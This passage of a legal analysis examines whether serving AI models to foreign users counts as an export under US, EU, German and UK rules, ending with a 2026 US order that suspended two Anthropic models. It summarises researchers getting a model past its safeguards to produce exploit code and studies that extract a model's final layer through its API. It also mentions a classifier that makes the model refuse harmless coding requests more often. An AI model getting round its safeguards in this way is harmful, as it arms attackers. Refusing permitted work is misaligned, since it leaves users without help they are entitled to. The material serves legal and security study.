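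BIS also said the provider was not the exporter of a customer's results, since the customer gets the main benefit from them. But a customer abroad can't be the exporter either, because the EAR define an exporter as a person in the United States, so there may be no exporter when a foreign customer downloads its own results.

Even if a service involved no export, US persons still needed a licence to provide it if they knew it would directly assist chemical or biological weapons work anywhere, or missile work in certain countries. Being aware of a high probability that it would do so counted as knowing.

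BIS could also attach conditions to hardware. One licence exception for computers barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using the exported machines, in person or over a network. BIS said such a condition would still apply if the new owner used the machine to provide a cloud service. It exempted services that draw on many machines at once, where nobody can tell which one a user has reached.

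The company had told BIS that it could not see what its customers were running. BIS warned that different facts might lead to different obligations.

### 2011: a cloud company's foreign staff

According to the law firm Nixon Peabody (2011), the second letter was about whether cloud companies need deemed-export licences for their foreign IT administrators who have access to customers' controlled technology.

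The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in a letter, which its *Advisory Opinions* page dates to 11 January 2011, that a provider makes no deemed export when a foreign administrator monitors or screens its customers' data. BIS reasoned from the 2009 letter that the provider is not the exporter of that data.

Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) points out the flaw in this. Someone who shows a foreign colleague a controlled drawing makes a deemed export without being an exporter in the ordinary sense, which is why the rule uses the word "deemed". The objection is convincing. BIS would have had a stronger argument if it had relied on its 2016 point that merely being able to access a file is not a release.

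The letter also left unclear who is responsible if an administrator does read a controlled file. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) concluded, by elimination, that it was the customer, although customers typically don't know where the servers are or the staff's nationalities.

The letter covers only what customers put on the servers, which is the more important limit for an AI laboratory. *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud* (deButts, 2014) notes that a foreign employee's access to other controlled software or technology could still require a licence. A laboratory's weights are its own property, so the letter doesn't cover its foreign engineers' access to them. It might help Amazon, which could describe the copy of Claude on its machines as a customer's content. But Amazon also sells access to Claude, and the company in the BIS letter was a much more passive host.

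### 2014: using a program without downloading it

The third letter is closest to the case of an AI model. A company asked about online shops where customers use a program, with all its features, on the seller's servers without downloading it. It also asked whether the seller would need a licence to offer a restricted type of encryption software to a foreign government in this way.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) concluded that remote use of software is not an export of that software. The foreign user sends data to an American server and gets processed data back, while the program stays on the server. BIS therefore had no basis for requiring a licence, even for the government customers.

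BIS applied the same reasoning to servers abroad. A seller could use a licence exception to send the encryption software to a private company in most countries so that the company could open an online shop there. If a government then used the software through that shop, that use would not be a reexport. By this reasoning, copying a model's weights from Virginia to London is an export, but using the London copy to answer questions is not another export.

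Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* calls this a literalist view, since the foreign user works with the program as if it were on his own hard drive. That is true while the service lasts, but the seller can end it, and the user can't copy or alter the program. BIS could have given this as a reason for treating remote use differently from having a copy, but it relied only on where the code was.

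It also added an unexplained qualification: "there may be export of technology in this context". It probably meant that the processed data could itself contain controlled technical information.

The letter doesn't mention sanctions, which the Treasury Department administers separately. Export Law Blog warns that a company serving a program to a user in Iran may be illegally exporting a service there, regardless of how BIS treats the software. The 2009 letter included a reminder about this.

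### Applying the letters to a model behind an API

An API customer abroad does much the same thing as the online shop's customer. If model weights count as software, the 2014 letter applies almost exactly, and serving the model is not an export.

If weights count as technology, as they did under ECCN 4E091, the 2014 letter is less useful because its firm conclusion covers only software. The developer would have to rely on the 2009 letter, where BIS asked whether the provider had sent the user goods, software or technology. A developer that returns only answers has sent none of its weights, so the result should be the same, unless the answers reveal the weights or contain other controlled technology.

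The company in the 2009 letter supplied computing power and couldn't see how customers used it, whereas an AI developer supplies the model and often screens requests for misuse. This difference shouldn't turn the service into an export, because BIS's main answer depended on what the provider sent, not on what it could see. But it makes the rule on weapons-related services much more relevant, because a developer whose monitoring has flagged a customer who seems to be making a nerve agent can hardly claim to be unaware of the risk.

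Some AI services send customers model weights as well as answers. If a developer lets a foreign company fine-tune a closed model and download the new weights, the download is an ordinary export.

SIPRI gives a narrower account of the American position on software as a service (SaaS), meaning programs that customers use on someone else's servers. It says access is not an export if end-to-end encryption keeps the cloud company from reaching the software, a condition that appears in neither the 2009 nor the 2014 letter. Such a condition would be a serious problem for AI models, which have to run on decrypted weights. It closely resembles the 2016 exclusion for encrypted files, so SIPRI has probably combined two separate rules.

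Cloud companies have relied heavily on the three letters. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a note by the law firm Mayer Brown, reports that the letters were still on BIS's website in June 2026, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic that API access to two of its models was a release. The letters offer less protection than a regulation would, because each one responds to a single company based on the facts that company gave.

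### "Making available" in the European Union

EU law defines exports more broadly. Under the *Dual-use Regulation 2021/821* (2021), an electronic export means transmitting software or technology to a destination outside the EU's customs territory, including "making available in an electronic form such software and technology" to people or companies outside it.

An older version of the regulation mentioned only transmission, and officials weren't sure how that applied to company intranets. If a firm in Lyon saved a controlled file where its staff in Brazil could open it, the firm might or might not have transmitted it. The Council of the European Union's *Export controls on transfers of software and technology by intangible means* (2005) said the question was still open and warned that a broad reading could have far-reaching consequences for researchers and industry.

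The current wording covers the file on the intranet. It is unclear whether it also covers a program that the person in Brazil can use but can't get a copy of. In everyday speech, a company that sells access to a program is making it available. But a lawyer for the company could argue that the regulation is about making the software itself available, and that the customer receives only the program's results.

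The regulation's preamble (European Union, 2021) calls for general licences or harmonised interpretations for some transmissions, such as those to a cloud. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE responded by asking for an explicit statement that SaaS is not an export. Its *Export Controls Tech Transfers* (2021) argues that users never receive the underlying code, so they can't pass it on. The association was still asking four years later. Its *Proposed guidelines on export controls for intangible technology transfers* (2025) argues that access to a hosted service "does not amount to transmission" as long as the user can't reach the code.

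The 2021 argument is the better one. Showing that nothing was transmitted in the ordinary sense does little to help a company when the legal definition of transmission includes making available. The point about passing on the code at least explains why a regulator might want to treat the two cases differently.

### The German and British answers

Germany's export control office, BAFA, says in *Immaterieller Technologietransfer (ITT)* that giving someone access to software as a service (SaaS) can be an export. It accepts that a user who can't download a program doesn't possess it, but reasons that being able to use the program at any time is in practice as good as possessing it.

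BAFA gives the example of a German company that puts listed engine-design software on a server outside the EU. Users enter equations and measurements to find the best design. Uploading the software is an export, and so is granting access to users in other countries. Whether granting access is an export depends on where the person who controls the access is, not on where the server is. A company in Munich could therefore export a program by opening an account for a customer in Brazil, even if the program never left Munich.

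BAFA makes an exception for encryption software that only protects the connection between the user and the service, because otherwise running almost any secure website might count as exporting encryption. BAFA also says that granting access from Germany is not an export if the technology went from one non-EU country to a server in another. If an American developer copied a model from California to Singapore, the developer's Munich office could open accounts for Brazilian users without exporting the model from Germany, although the work might count as brokering.

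A developer serving a listed model from Germany could argue that this doesn't meet the leaflet's condition that the company can no longer control later access, because an API provider can check every request and close any account. The argument is reasonable, but BAFA would probably reject it, since it treats access to the engine software as an export even though the software's owner could close accounts too. The leaflet doesn't bind the courts, so the developer could try the argument there.

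British officials reach the opposite result with a very similar example. In *Exporting military or dual-use technology*, "Company H" uses its intranet to offer, as a service, controlled software for designing aircraft flight controls. Using the software from abroad needs no licence, but viewing or downloading the resulting data abroad may need one if the data contains controlled technology.

An AI developer in London could reasonably rely on this, but with some care, because the example is about software on a company's own network and a public API is open to many more people. If Britain listed weights as technology, its stricter guidance on access to technology would apply instead. The outcome should be the same, though, because an API customer doesn't open the file containing the weights.

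For now the disagreement has little effect on general-purpose models, because none of these countries appears to list them. It could already affect a specialised model, such as one fine-tuned to produce spyware, if the model falls under the Wassenaar entry for such software. A developer in London could probably let a customer in Brazil use that model through an API without a licence for the model, while a developer in Munich would probably need one.

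SIPRI notes that some EU states don't seem to have settled on a consistent reading, and it thinks harmonisation is unlikely soon. It also says the stricter rule is hard to enforce. An investigator may have to establish where the server, the software company, the cloud company and the customer were, who controlled access at each step, and whether a particular customer actually had access. Much of that evidence could be in another country.

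### The Remote Access Security Act

The US Congress has considered giving the government a separate power to control remote access, whether or not it counts as an "export". The *Remote Access Security Act* would add "remote access" to the activities that the government can control under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute behind the EAR.

The version that passed the House defines remote access using four elements:

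- A foreign person gets access to an item under US export jurisdiction.
- The access is through a network connection, such as the internet or a cloud service.
- The person is somewhere other than where the item is.
- The Secretary of Commerce has determined that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

The access can be deliberate, knowing, reckless or negligent, but the bill doesn't lower the level of intent that prosecutors must prove in a criminal case.

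The definition doesn't require anything to cross a border. It could cover a Canadian in Toronto who uses American chips in a data centre across the city, or a foreign student in Boston who uses a server in Virginia. The Commerce Department could apply the power to users from any foreign country, although the advocacy group FDD Action (2026), which supports the bill, emphasises users from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

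The bill covers any item under US export jurisdiction, including chips, software and technology, but doesn't mention AI models. In *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, the law firm Baker McKenzie expects the bill to cover both software as a service (SaaS) and rented servers, known as infrastructure as a service (IaaS).

A foreign user of a chatbot could therefore fall under the bill in two ways, since they use both the model and the chips that run it. This would matter most for open-weight models. Published weights are generally outside the EAR, so BIS couldn't regulate access to Kimi K3 as access to a controlled model. If an American company served Kimi K3 on advanced chips in Virginia, BIS might still be able to regulate access to the chips.

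The bill doesn't define "access", so it is less certain that a person who receives only a model's answers has access to its weights. The fourth element refers to the "use" of an item, which suggests that using a model would be enough. A developer challenging a restriction could argue that its customers have access to a service but not to the weights.

Passing the bill wouldn't cut anyone off immediately, because nothing counts as remote access until the Secretary has determined that the item poses a serious risk. Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026) makes the bill sound more automatic than it is by describing it as prohibiting foreign entities from getting remote access to controlled items without a licence. The Commerce Department would also have to tell two congressional committees about any planned regulations, including the risk they address and their effect on the economy,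 but the committees couldn't veto the regulations.

Once restrictions existed, both the foreign user and the company that provided access could face penalties.

The version introduced in April 2025, the US Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), had a wider definition than the 2026 text, with a second category for access other than through a network connection. A bill that the House passed in the previous Congress would also have added offensive cyber operations to the uses that export controls are meant to prevent. The 2026 text leaves that out, although cyberattacks were reportedly the concern behind the June letter to Anthropic.

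The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's legislation-tracking page *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* still listed it there in August.

The annual defence bill offers another route, since Congress often uses it to pass measures that have stalled elsewhere. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another. In early December Congress was still deciding which chip controls to include, and it was unclear whether the final text would cover remote access. BIS had issued its November rule on rented computing power without waiting for the new statute.

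### Does the bill show that BIS lacks the power now?

Mayer Brown argues that the bill suggests BIS cannot already regulate remote access, since Congress would otherwise have little reason to give it that power. The bill's text supports this. It adds "remote access" next to "export", "reexport" and "in-country transfer" throughout the 2018 statute, which would be mostly redundant if those terms already covered it. In one passage, the bill also adds "remote access" after "release", the term the Commerce Department used for API access in its letter to Anthropic.

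The government could reply that Congress may only be clarifying the law, since legislators often amend a statute to end a dispute even when they think it already supports their position. The bill does not state whether BIS already has the power. FDD Action's description supports both readings, saying that BIS has "no authority" to require a licence when foreigners train models on advanced chips through the cloud, but also that the bill would be "making clear" that export control law covers cloud computing.

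A more basic problem with Mayer Brown's argument is that only the House has passed the bill. American courts are usually reluctant to interpret an older statute by looking at what a later Congress proposed, and the views of one chamber in 2026 are weak evidence of what both chambers meant in 2018.

The bill also responds mainly to Chinese companies renting advanced chips. Even if BIS lacks power over those rentals, it could still have power over a service whose answers reveal controlled technology, because the existing rules on technology would cover those answers. This argument would justify requiring a licence only for such answers, not for every question a foreigner asks.

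The government could also point to the conditions in the 2009 letter, which show that BIS has restricted network access before. But BIS attached those conditions to its permission to export computers, so they don't show that it can restrict access to a server that stays in Virginia. The rule on weapons-related services doesn't help the government much either, because it applies to specific uses that the provider knows about.

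BIS probably lacks a general power over remote use. It explained in 2009 and 2014 that nothing is exported when the provider sends nothing controlled to the user, and that explanation is stronger evidence than the bill. A company challenging a restriction could make the same argument even if Congress had never considered the bill or if the bill died in the Senate.

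## When a model's answers are themselves controlled exports

Even if serving a model to a user in Brazil doesn't export the model, one of its answers might still be an export. BIS said in its 2014 letter that a remote customer might receive controlled technology. Suppose the user asks for the design of a listed radar component and the model supplies it. The user now has the same information as if an American engineer had emailed the drawing, and the law on model weights doesn't affect whether that transfer is an export.

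If serving a restricted model to foreign customers counted as exporting it, the provider could need a licence for every one of them, even one who only wants a recipe. If only some answers are exports, the provider needs a licence to send a radar design but not a recipe. Rozenshtein thinks the EAR's definition of technology arguably covers answers that help someone carry out a cyberattack, but finds it far from clear that remote use of a model is an export.

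### Information counts whoever wrote it

Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel, two former State Department lawyers at the Law Reform Institute, argue for treating answers as exports in Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*. In their view, the legal definitions depend on what information is for, not on who wrote it. The EAR definition of "technology", reproduced in *Technology Definitions* by DTSA, the Pentagon's technology security agency, covers information in any form, from blueprints to conversation. Neither this definition nor the ITAR definition of "technical data", the equivalent term for weapons, requires a human author.

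Under a note to the EAR definition of "technology", modifying the design of an existing item creates a new item, and information for the modified design is technology for that new item. A model that starts from a published design and improves it could therefore produce controlled technology if the improved item is on the control list.

Most answers would still fall outside these definitions. The ITAR text on CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces the regulations, excludes principles commonly taught in schools and universities, as well as general descriptions of weapon systems. A model can explain to anyone how radar works, but the exact dimensions and materials of a military antenna could be controlled.

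### Who exports an answer

Khawam and Schnabel think the exporter is probably the company that developed the model and serves it. The user can't be the exporter because the user receives the information. The company decides who gets access and what safeguards to build, which fits the EAR's description of an exporter as the party with authority to control the sending. Civil liability for export violations is strict, meaning the government doesn't have to prove intent or carelessness. The company therefore wouldn't automatically escape liability if a user got a controlled answer by jailbreaking the model, or getting around its safeguards.

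Developers could reasonably cite BIS's 2009 letter in reply. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), the letter means that a cloud provider isn't the exporter of technology its customers create. A developer could argue that it likewise isn't the exporter of an answer that a user prompts for and saves. The argument by elimination is also weak because a foreign customer's download may have no exporter.

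Khawam and Schnabel probably still have the better argument about the radar design. The company in the 2009 letter supplied only computing power, whereas here the developer's model supplies the technical content in response to a user's question. The developer's position is stronger if a customer uploads its own controlled drawings and asks the model to check them for errors, because the technology came from the customer.

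Khawam and Schnabel limit their conclusion to closed models that the developer serves itself. If an American start-up builds an engineering assistant on another company's model and sells it abroad, the start-up seems the more natural exporter because it decides who receives the answers. But the model's developer controls most of the safeguards, so BIS could reasonably look at both companies.

It is also unclear whether the EAR apply when a copy of the model in London answers a user there. The answer is generated in London, so it is not exported from the United States. But the EAR also cover American-origin technology abroad and some foreign technology with American content, so BIS might still claim authority over the answer. It would first have to explain how to determine the origin of text generated in London from American weights.

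### Does public information stay exempt?

Models learn largely from public text. The EAR don't cover information that legally counts as "published", and ITAR doesn't cover what counts as "public domain". These exclusions exempt a great many answers, but Khawam and Schnabel give several reasons why they don't exempt all of them.

A model can combine scattered facts into instructions that nobody has published. ITAR's exemption for public information also lists particular channels, such as bookshops and public libraries, while the EAR's covers anything available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, including ordinary websites. The same fact could therefore qualify under the EAR but not under ITAR. Khawam and Schnabel also argue that an answer isn't published merely because the chatbot is open to the public, since the model writes it for one person.

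A developer could dispute that last point, because the Bureau of Industry and Security counts information as published if anyone can get it through an unrestricted subscription, and anyone can subscribe to a popular chatbot and ask the same question. However, the rule covers information that is already available, and most answers don't exist until somebody asks for them. The argument also gets weaker as the developer screens customers more carefully and refuses more dangerous requests, because those steps make the subscription more restricted.

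Some information stays controlled even after publication. For example, the EAR still cover certain files posted on the internet that a machine tool can use directly to make the frame of a gun. If a model reproduced such a file, the copy already online would not exempt the model's output from the EAR.

### The Law Reform Institute's test

Khawam and Schnabel's institute tested whether models already produce controlled information. It worked with an ITAR expert who had previously analysed for the State Department whether items fell under the arms rules. Together they asked publicly available models from four leading US developers about several categories of defence articles on the US Munitions List, the ITAR control list. They used plain queries and did not try to get around the models' safeguards.

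Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled technical data in at least one category. The institute hasn't disclosed the categories, because it doesn't want to give others a guide to evading the rules.

Khawam and Schnabel acknowledge that the result is a proof of concept, and it doesn't show how often models give such answers. The classification was an expert's judgement, not a formal decision by the State Department.

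Nobody checked the answers by building the items. This matters legally as well as for safety, because a wrong design may not be information that anyone needs to make the weapon. But the test could easily understate the problem now, because it took place no later than 2025 and used only plain questions. Current models are more capable, and a determined user would try harder.

### Classifying an answer before sending it

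A chatbot has to respond in seconds, while a specialist can spend hours comparing a technical document with the control lists. The chatbot's provider would also need to know whether the information was already public and who was asking. Khawam and Schnabel give the example of the same information going to three people. Sending it to a Canadian in Canada may require no licence, giving it to a South African in the United States may be a deemed export, and sending it to a Russian in Russia may be prohibited altogether.

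Users can hide their location, lie about their nationality, or disguise a request as ordinary coding help or fiction. Asking for a design one harmless-looking piece at a time might also work, since the rules could cover the full set of answers but none of them individually.

*Tech Policy Press' Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* describes the underlying mismatch between export controls, which governments designed for separate transfers of an identifiable item, and a served model, which is continuously available. A company can classify a drawing once and record the result. A developer can also ask BIS for an official classification, but it can't ask for one for every answer its model might give.

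The sensible compromise for developers is to filter the most dangerous material, though a filter will miss some controlled answers and block some lawful ones. Developers who do nothing risk penalties. Refusing whole subjects would make the models much less useful to many engineers and students, because export control lists cover so much of aerospace, electronics and manufacturing.

A foreign employee at an AI lab may also get a controlled answer from an unreleased model, even if she has no access to its weights or source code. Unreleased models may be more capable than public ones and have fewer safeguards. But the employer knows her nationality and can log what she asks, so the technology control plans that companies already use would work much better inside a lab than on a public website.

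### Guidance, safe harbours and their costs

Khawam and Schnabel want the government to concentrate on the most sensitive technologies and accept that no filter is perfect. Under their approach, it would demand strict precautions for missile guidance, for example, and be more flexible about ordinary dual-use items. It would also consider whether foreign models can give the same answers, because making an American model refuse to explain a process achieves little if Kimi K3 readily explains it.

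This is better than expecting developers to classify every answer, but it has drawbacks. Flexible rules would let some controlled information out, and companies would lobby to have their products treated as low-risk. Comparing foreign models would take continual testing, because an answer that only an American model can give today may be available from a Chinese one next month. The EAR already allow BIS to relax a control when foreign suppliers offer a comparable item, but BIS assesses items one at a time.

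The First Amendment may also limit these rules. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark and Scher, 2025) observes that the amendment may give model outputs some protection. A narrow rule on detailed weapon designs would probably be easier to defend than one that discouraged answers about whole fields of engineering.

A model's ability to give controlled answers doesn't always justify cutting off the whole model. Harvard Law Review points out that answers nobody has yet requested are only potential, and BIS itself says that isn't enough for a release. A government could still argue that a model's safeguards are so poor that controlled answers are bound to get out, but it would need evidence about the safeguards.

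Export controls are a more urgent problem for safety testing. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) explains that testers deliberately try to get a model to help with biological weapons, so they may produce the information that the rules control. Many of the best testers are foreign, and a licence to share the results with them can take a month or more, while competition pushes developers to finish their tests in weeks.

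The EAR let companies share certain biological technologies, without a licence, with nationals of the 43 countries in the Australia Group, which coordinates controls on chemical and biological weapons. ITAR has no equivalent general permission, and its exemptions for Britain, Canada and Australia exclude controlled information on biological agents. The agencies that administer the two sets of rules can issue licences that last several years, which would help with a regular team but not with a specialist who joins at the last minute.

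In October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for general authorisations covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear testing of AI models. Bloomfield and colleagues propose guidance, faster reviews and a narrow exemption, or safe harbour, for approved organisations. Conditions for the exemption could include personnel screening, a list of low-risk countries, records of each test and periodic audits. They would limit it to testing, so that developers remain liable for what public models reveal and the risk of penalties still gives companies a reason to test carefully.

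### What else comes through the interface

Some interfaces return token probabilities as well as text. At each step a model assigns a probability to every token it could produce next, and developers use these probabilities to judge how confident the model is. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) reports that interfaces typically give the probabilities of at most 20 tokens. The probabilities describe the model's output and aren't weights, but researchers have shown that an interface can indirectly reveal a small part of the weights.

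In March 2024, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues reported in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that they had recovered the final layer of two older OpenAI models, in mathematically transformed form, for under $20. They also found the width (the number of values passed from layer to layer) of a newer model, gpt-3.5-turbo. They saw no obvious way to extend their work beyond one layer. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, published the same month, separately put gpt-3.5-turbo's width at no more than about 4,650.

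OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response to Carlini and colleagues, making the recovery harder or more expensive. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) reports that by October 2025 OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that still gave access to token probabilities, and only for a few models. The paper found that a fuller recovery of the last layer's parameters was impractical for large commercial models, and estimated that the queries alone would cost more than $16 million for a model with 70 billion parameters. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer quotes an error message saying that token probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models".

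Withholding probabilities doesn't remove the risk entirely. Chen and Gong reported in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (October 2026) that they had recovered the output layer of a small model from its answers alone, again in a transformed form. They also tested a countermeasure that stopped this leak.

Nobody could run a model with only its final layer. In a 70-billion-parameter model with a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, that layer has about 1.05 billion parameters, or 1.5 per cent of the total. Governments worry more about distillation, which means training a rival model on the answers, but that doesn't transfer the original weights either. It would be excessive to treat every API customer as a recipient of the weights because one layer can leak, though a provider that knew its interface leaked whole layers and did nothing would be in a weaker position.

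A foreign customer who fine-tunes a closed model still receives only answers, not the weights, if the provider keeps the new version on its own servers. But if a turbine maker trains the model on its confidential designs, the answers could then contain controlled technology, and any foreign contractor the company gives a login could get them too. The turbine maker would more naturally count as the exporter than the provider would, because it supplied the designs and chose the contractor.

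## The 2026 US order that cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required a licence before any foreigner could use either of two Anthropic models for any purpose. The requirement lasted 18 days. It was much broader than one limited to dangerous answers, which would not affect most uses of a model.

### Release and shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so the company offered it only to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity work, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its classifiers (smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation) blocked requests that looked like hacking. Anthropic also sent Fable 5 queries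 on some topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

Researchers at Amazon soon found a way around the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Officials and Anthropic disagree about how serious this was. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the technique enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company later tried the exploit task on eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and all eight produced the same demonstration.

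Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the government could check it because Anthropic named the models. How much the result matters depends on the purpose of the control. Tech Policy Press distinguishes between controls on models that add to what an adversary can already do and controls on any model with a dangerous ability. Anthropic's test is a strong objection to the first kind of control but a weaker one to the second, because a government may not want to wait for proof that an ability is new when it can't undo its spread.

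The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. It was an "is-informed" letter, which BIS uses to impose a licence requirement on a single company. Anthropic needed a licence to export or transfer the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. He mentioned a risk that foreign military intelligence would get the models, but gave no evidence for it.

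Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to chip companies, usually about particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

Anthropic could still legally have served Americans in the United States. But the order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to identify those customers, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening. Its other models stayed available.

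### How the government lifted the controls

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter that Sunday asking the government to relent. Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials the next day, according to the Reuters report *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), published in the Miami Herald.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter exempting "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the exemption covered organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time.

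He left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, so for four days a foreign engineer at Anthropic could lawfully use the version with fewer safeguards but not Fable 5, which had more. This makes some sense if officials were mainly worried about how many people could access Fable 5.

Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June. According to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026), Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and report security risks, work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and disclose malicious activity involving the two models. Commerce reserved the right to bring back the requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

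| Period | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | General public | A few Glasswing partners |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | US organisations that the government had approved |
| From 1 July | General public | Approved organisations, with wider access under discussion |

Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also makes Fable 5 refuse harmless coding and debugging requests more often. The company promised the government early access to its most capable models and a share of its computing power for testing and research. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) said it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

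### Interim controls on emerging technology

One of the two legal provisions Lutnick relied on is section 4817 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under this section, the government identifies emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security, and Commerce then controls their export. The section is meant for new technology that the control list doesn't yet cover.

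The text gives Lutnick some support. In FindLaw's copy, it lets Commerce use interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export". That fairly describes an is-informed letter, so he didn't need to publish a regulation before acting.

However, the interim controls cover technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", and that subsection requires an interagency process with a period for public comment. In a letter to Lutnick dated 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the U.S. House of Representatives asked whether Commerce had followed this process and, if not, why it thought it could skip it.

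In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026). He was comparing is-informed letters with licence applications, which the State, Defense and Energy departments normally review. He may be right about is-informed letters in general, but his answer doesn't address section 4817, under which the interagency process is for identifying the technology. That section looks like a weak ground for the order unless the government had already identified these models or something that includes them.

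Calling a model "technology" is also a problem, because technology has to be information necessary for some other item. Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick didn't identify what Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were necessary for. He couldn't rely on 4E091, which named weights directly, because BIS was no longer enforcing it.

### Military-intelligence end use

The other provision, section 744.22 of the EAR, normally stops an American company from exporting any item subject to the EAR when the company knows the item is for military intelligence in certain countries. *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), names Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela among them. BIS added these controls in 2021. A typical case would be a company selling data-analysis software to a Chinese military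 spy agency.

Paragraph (b) lets BIS inform a company that it needs a licence for specific exports because of an unacceptable risk that the item will reach such a user. This power suits AI models better than section 4817 does because it covers any item subject to the EAR. BIS doesn't have to show that a model is an emerging technology or that it is on the control list.

The order required a licence for access by any foreigner anywhere in the world, including ordinary users in friendly countries such as Canada, so it is hard to describe as a control on specific exports. The government could reply that a spy could easily hide their identity and sign up through a Canadian company. That would justify checks on customers in friendly countries, and perhaps licences for some of them, but it is a much weaker reason for requiring a licence for all of them.

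The order also covered sending the models abroad, moving them between foreign countries and letting foreign employees work on them, and this part had a stronger legal basis. Closed weights are subject to the EAR, so BIS could plausibly use section 744.22 to require a licence before Anthropic copied them to a server in London. Rozenshtein, writing before Bloomberg published the letter, thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face and applied most clearly to weights.

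Ordinary customers never receive the weights. Both provisions give BIS power over exports, reexports and transfers within a country, so neither authorizes the government to restrict these customers' access unless using a model counts as one of those activities.

### Is access an export?

The government's best practical argument is that the harm comes from using the models. Someone who wants to break into a hospital's network needs a list of its software flaws. They can get one from Mythos 5 without having the weights, so a control on weights alone would not stop them.

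But the argument is about why Congress might want to control access, and doesn't show that the current rules do. Section 744.22 covers the use of an item after someone exports it, and a service doesn't become an export because its use is dangerous.

The government could also argue that access eventually gives away the model, because a foreign laboratory could train a rival model on its answers, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review notes that Anthropic has often warned about Chinese laboratories doing this, so the company would find it awkward to dismiss the risk in court. Tech Policy Press cites a report, based on a single source, that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy it this way. Anthropic says the government never raised this concern.

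Distillation is a concern when a customer sends millions of carefully chosen questions, so it is a poor reason to treat a single question from one person as a transfer of the model.

The simplest argument against the government is that a customer who uses a model remotely receives no weights or code. BIS had treated remote use of software as outside its export controls in its three advisory opinions, and the House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to give BIS the power to control such use.

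How much the regulations themselves help the government depends on where the user is. For a foreign national in Boston, the government has to show a deemed export. It faces the same objections as in the case of the salesperson with the internal chat tool, namely that potential access is not a release and that the deemed-export rule excludes object code despite the risk of reverse engineering.

The object-code comparison is less useful for a Canadian in Toronto, because sending object code out of the United States is still an export. Her case depends on whether Anthropic has sent the model out of the country. By the reasoning of BIS's 2014 letter, nothing is exported when she queries the model, whether she uses it on American servers or uses a copy already in Canada.

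The EAR don't cover software that its owner has made widely available to the public, and Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic could have used this exception for Fable 5. The argument would normally fail because Anthropic has never published the model. But if giving a customer access releases the model, as Lutnick's reading implies, then Anthropic had released Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, which looks a lot like publishing it. The government would have to answer that the distribution was never unrestricted because Anthropic could refuse customers. The exception wouldn't help with Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use.

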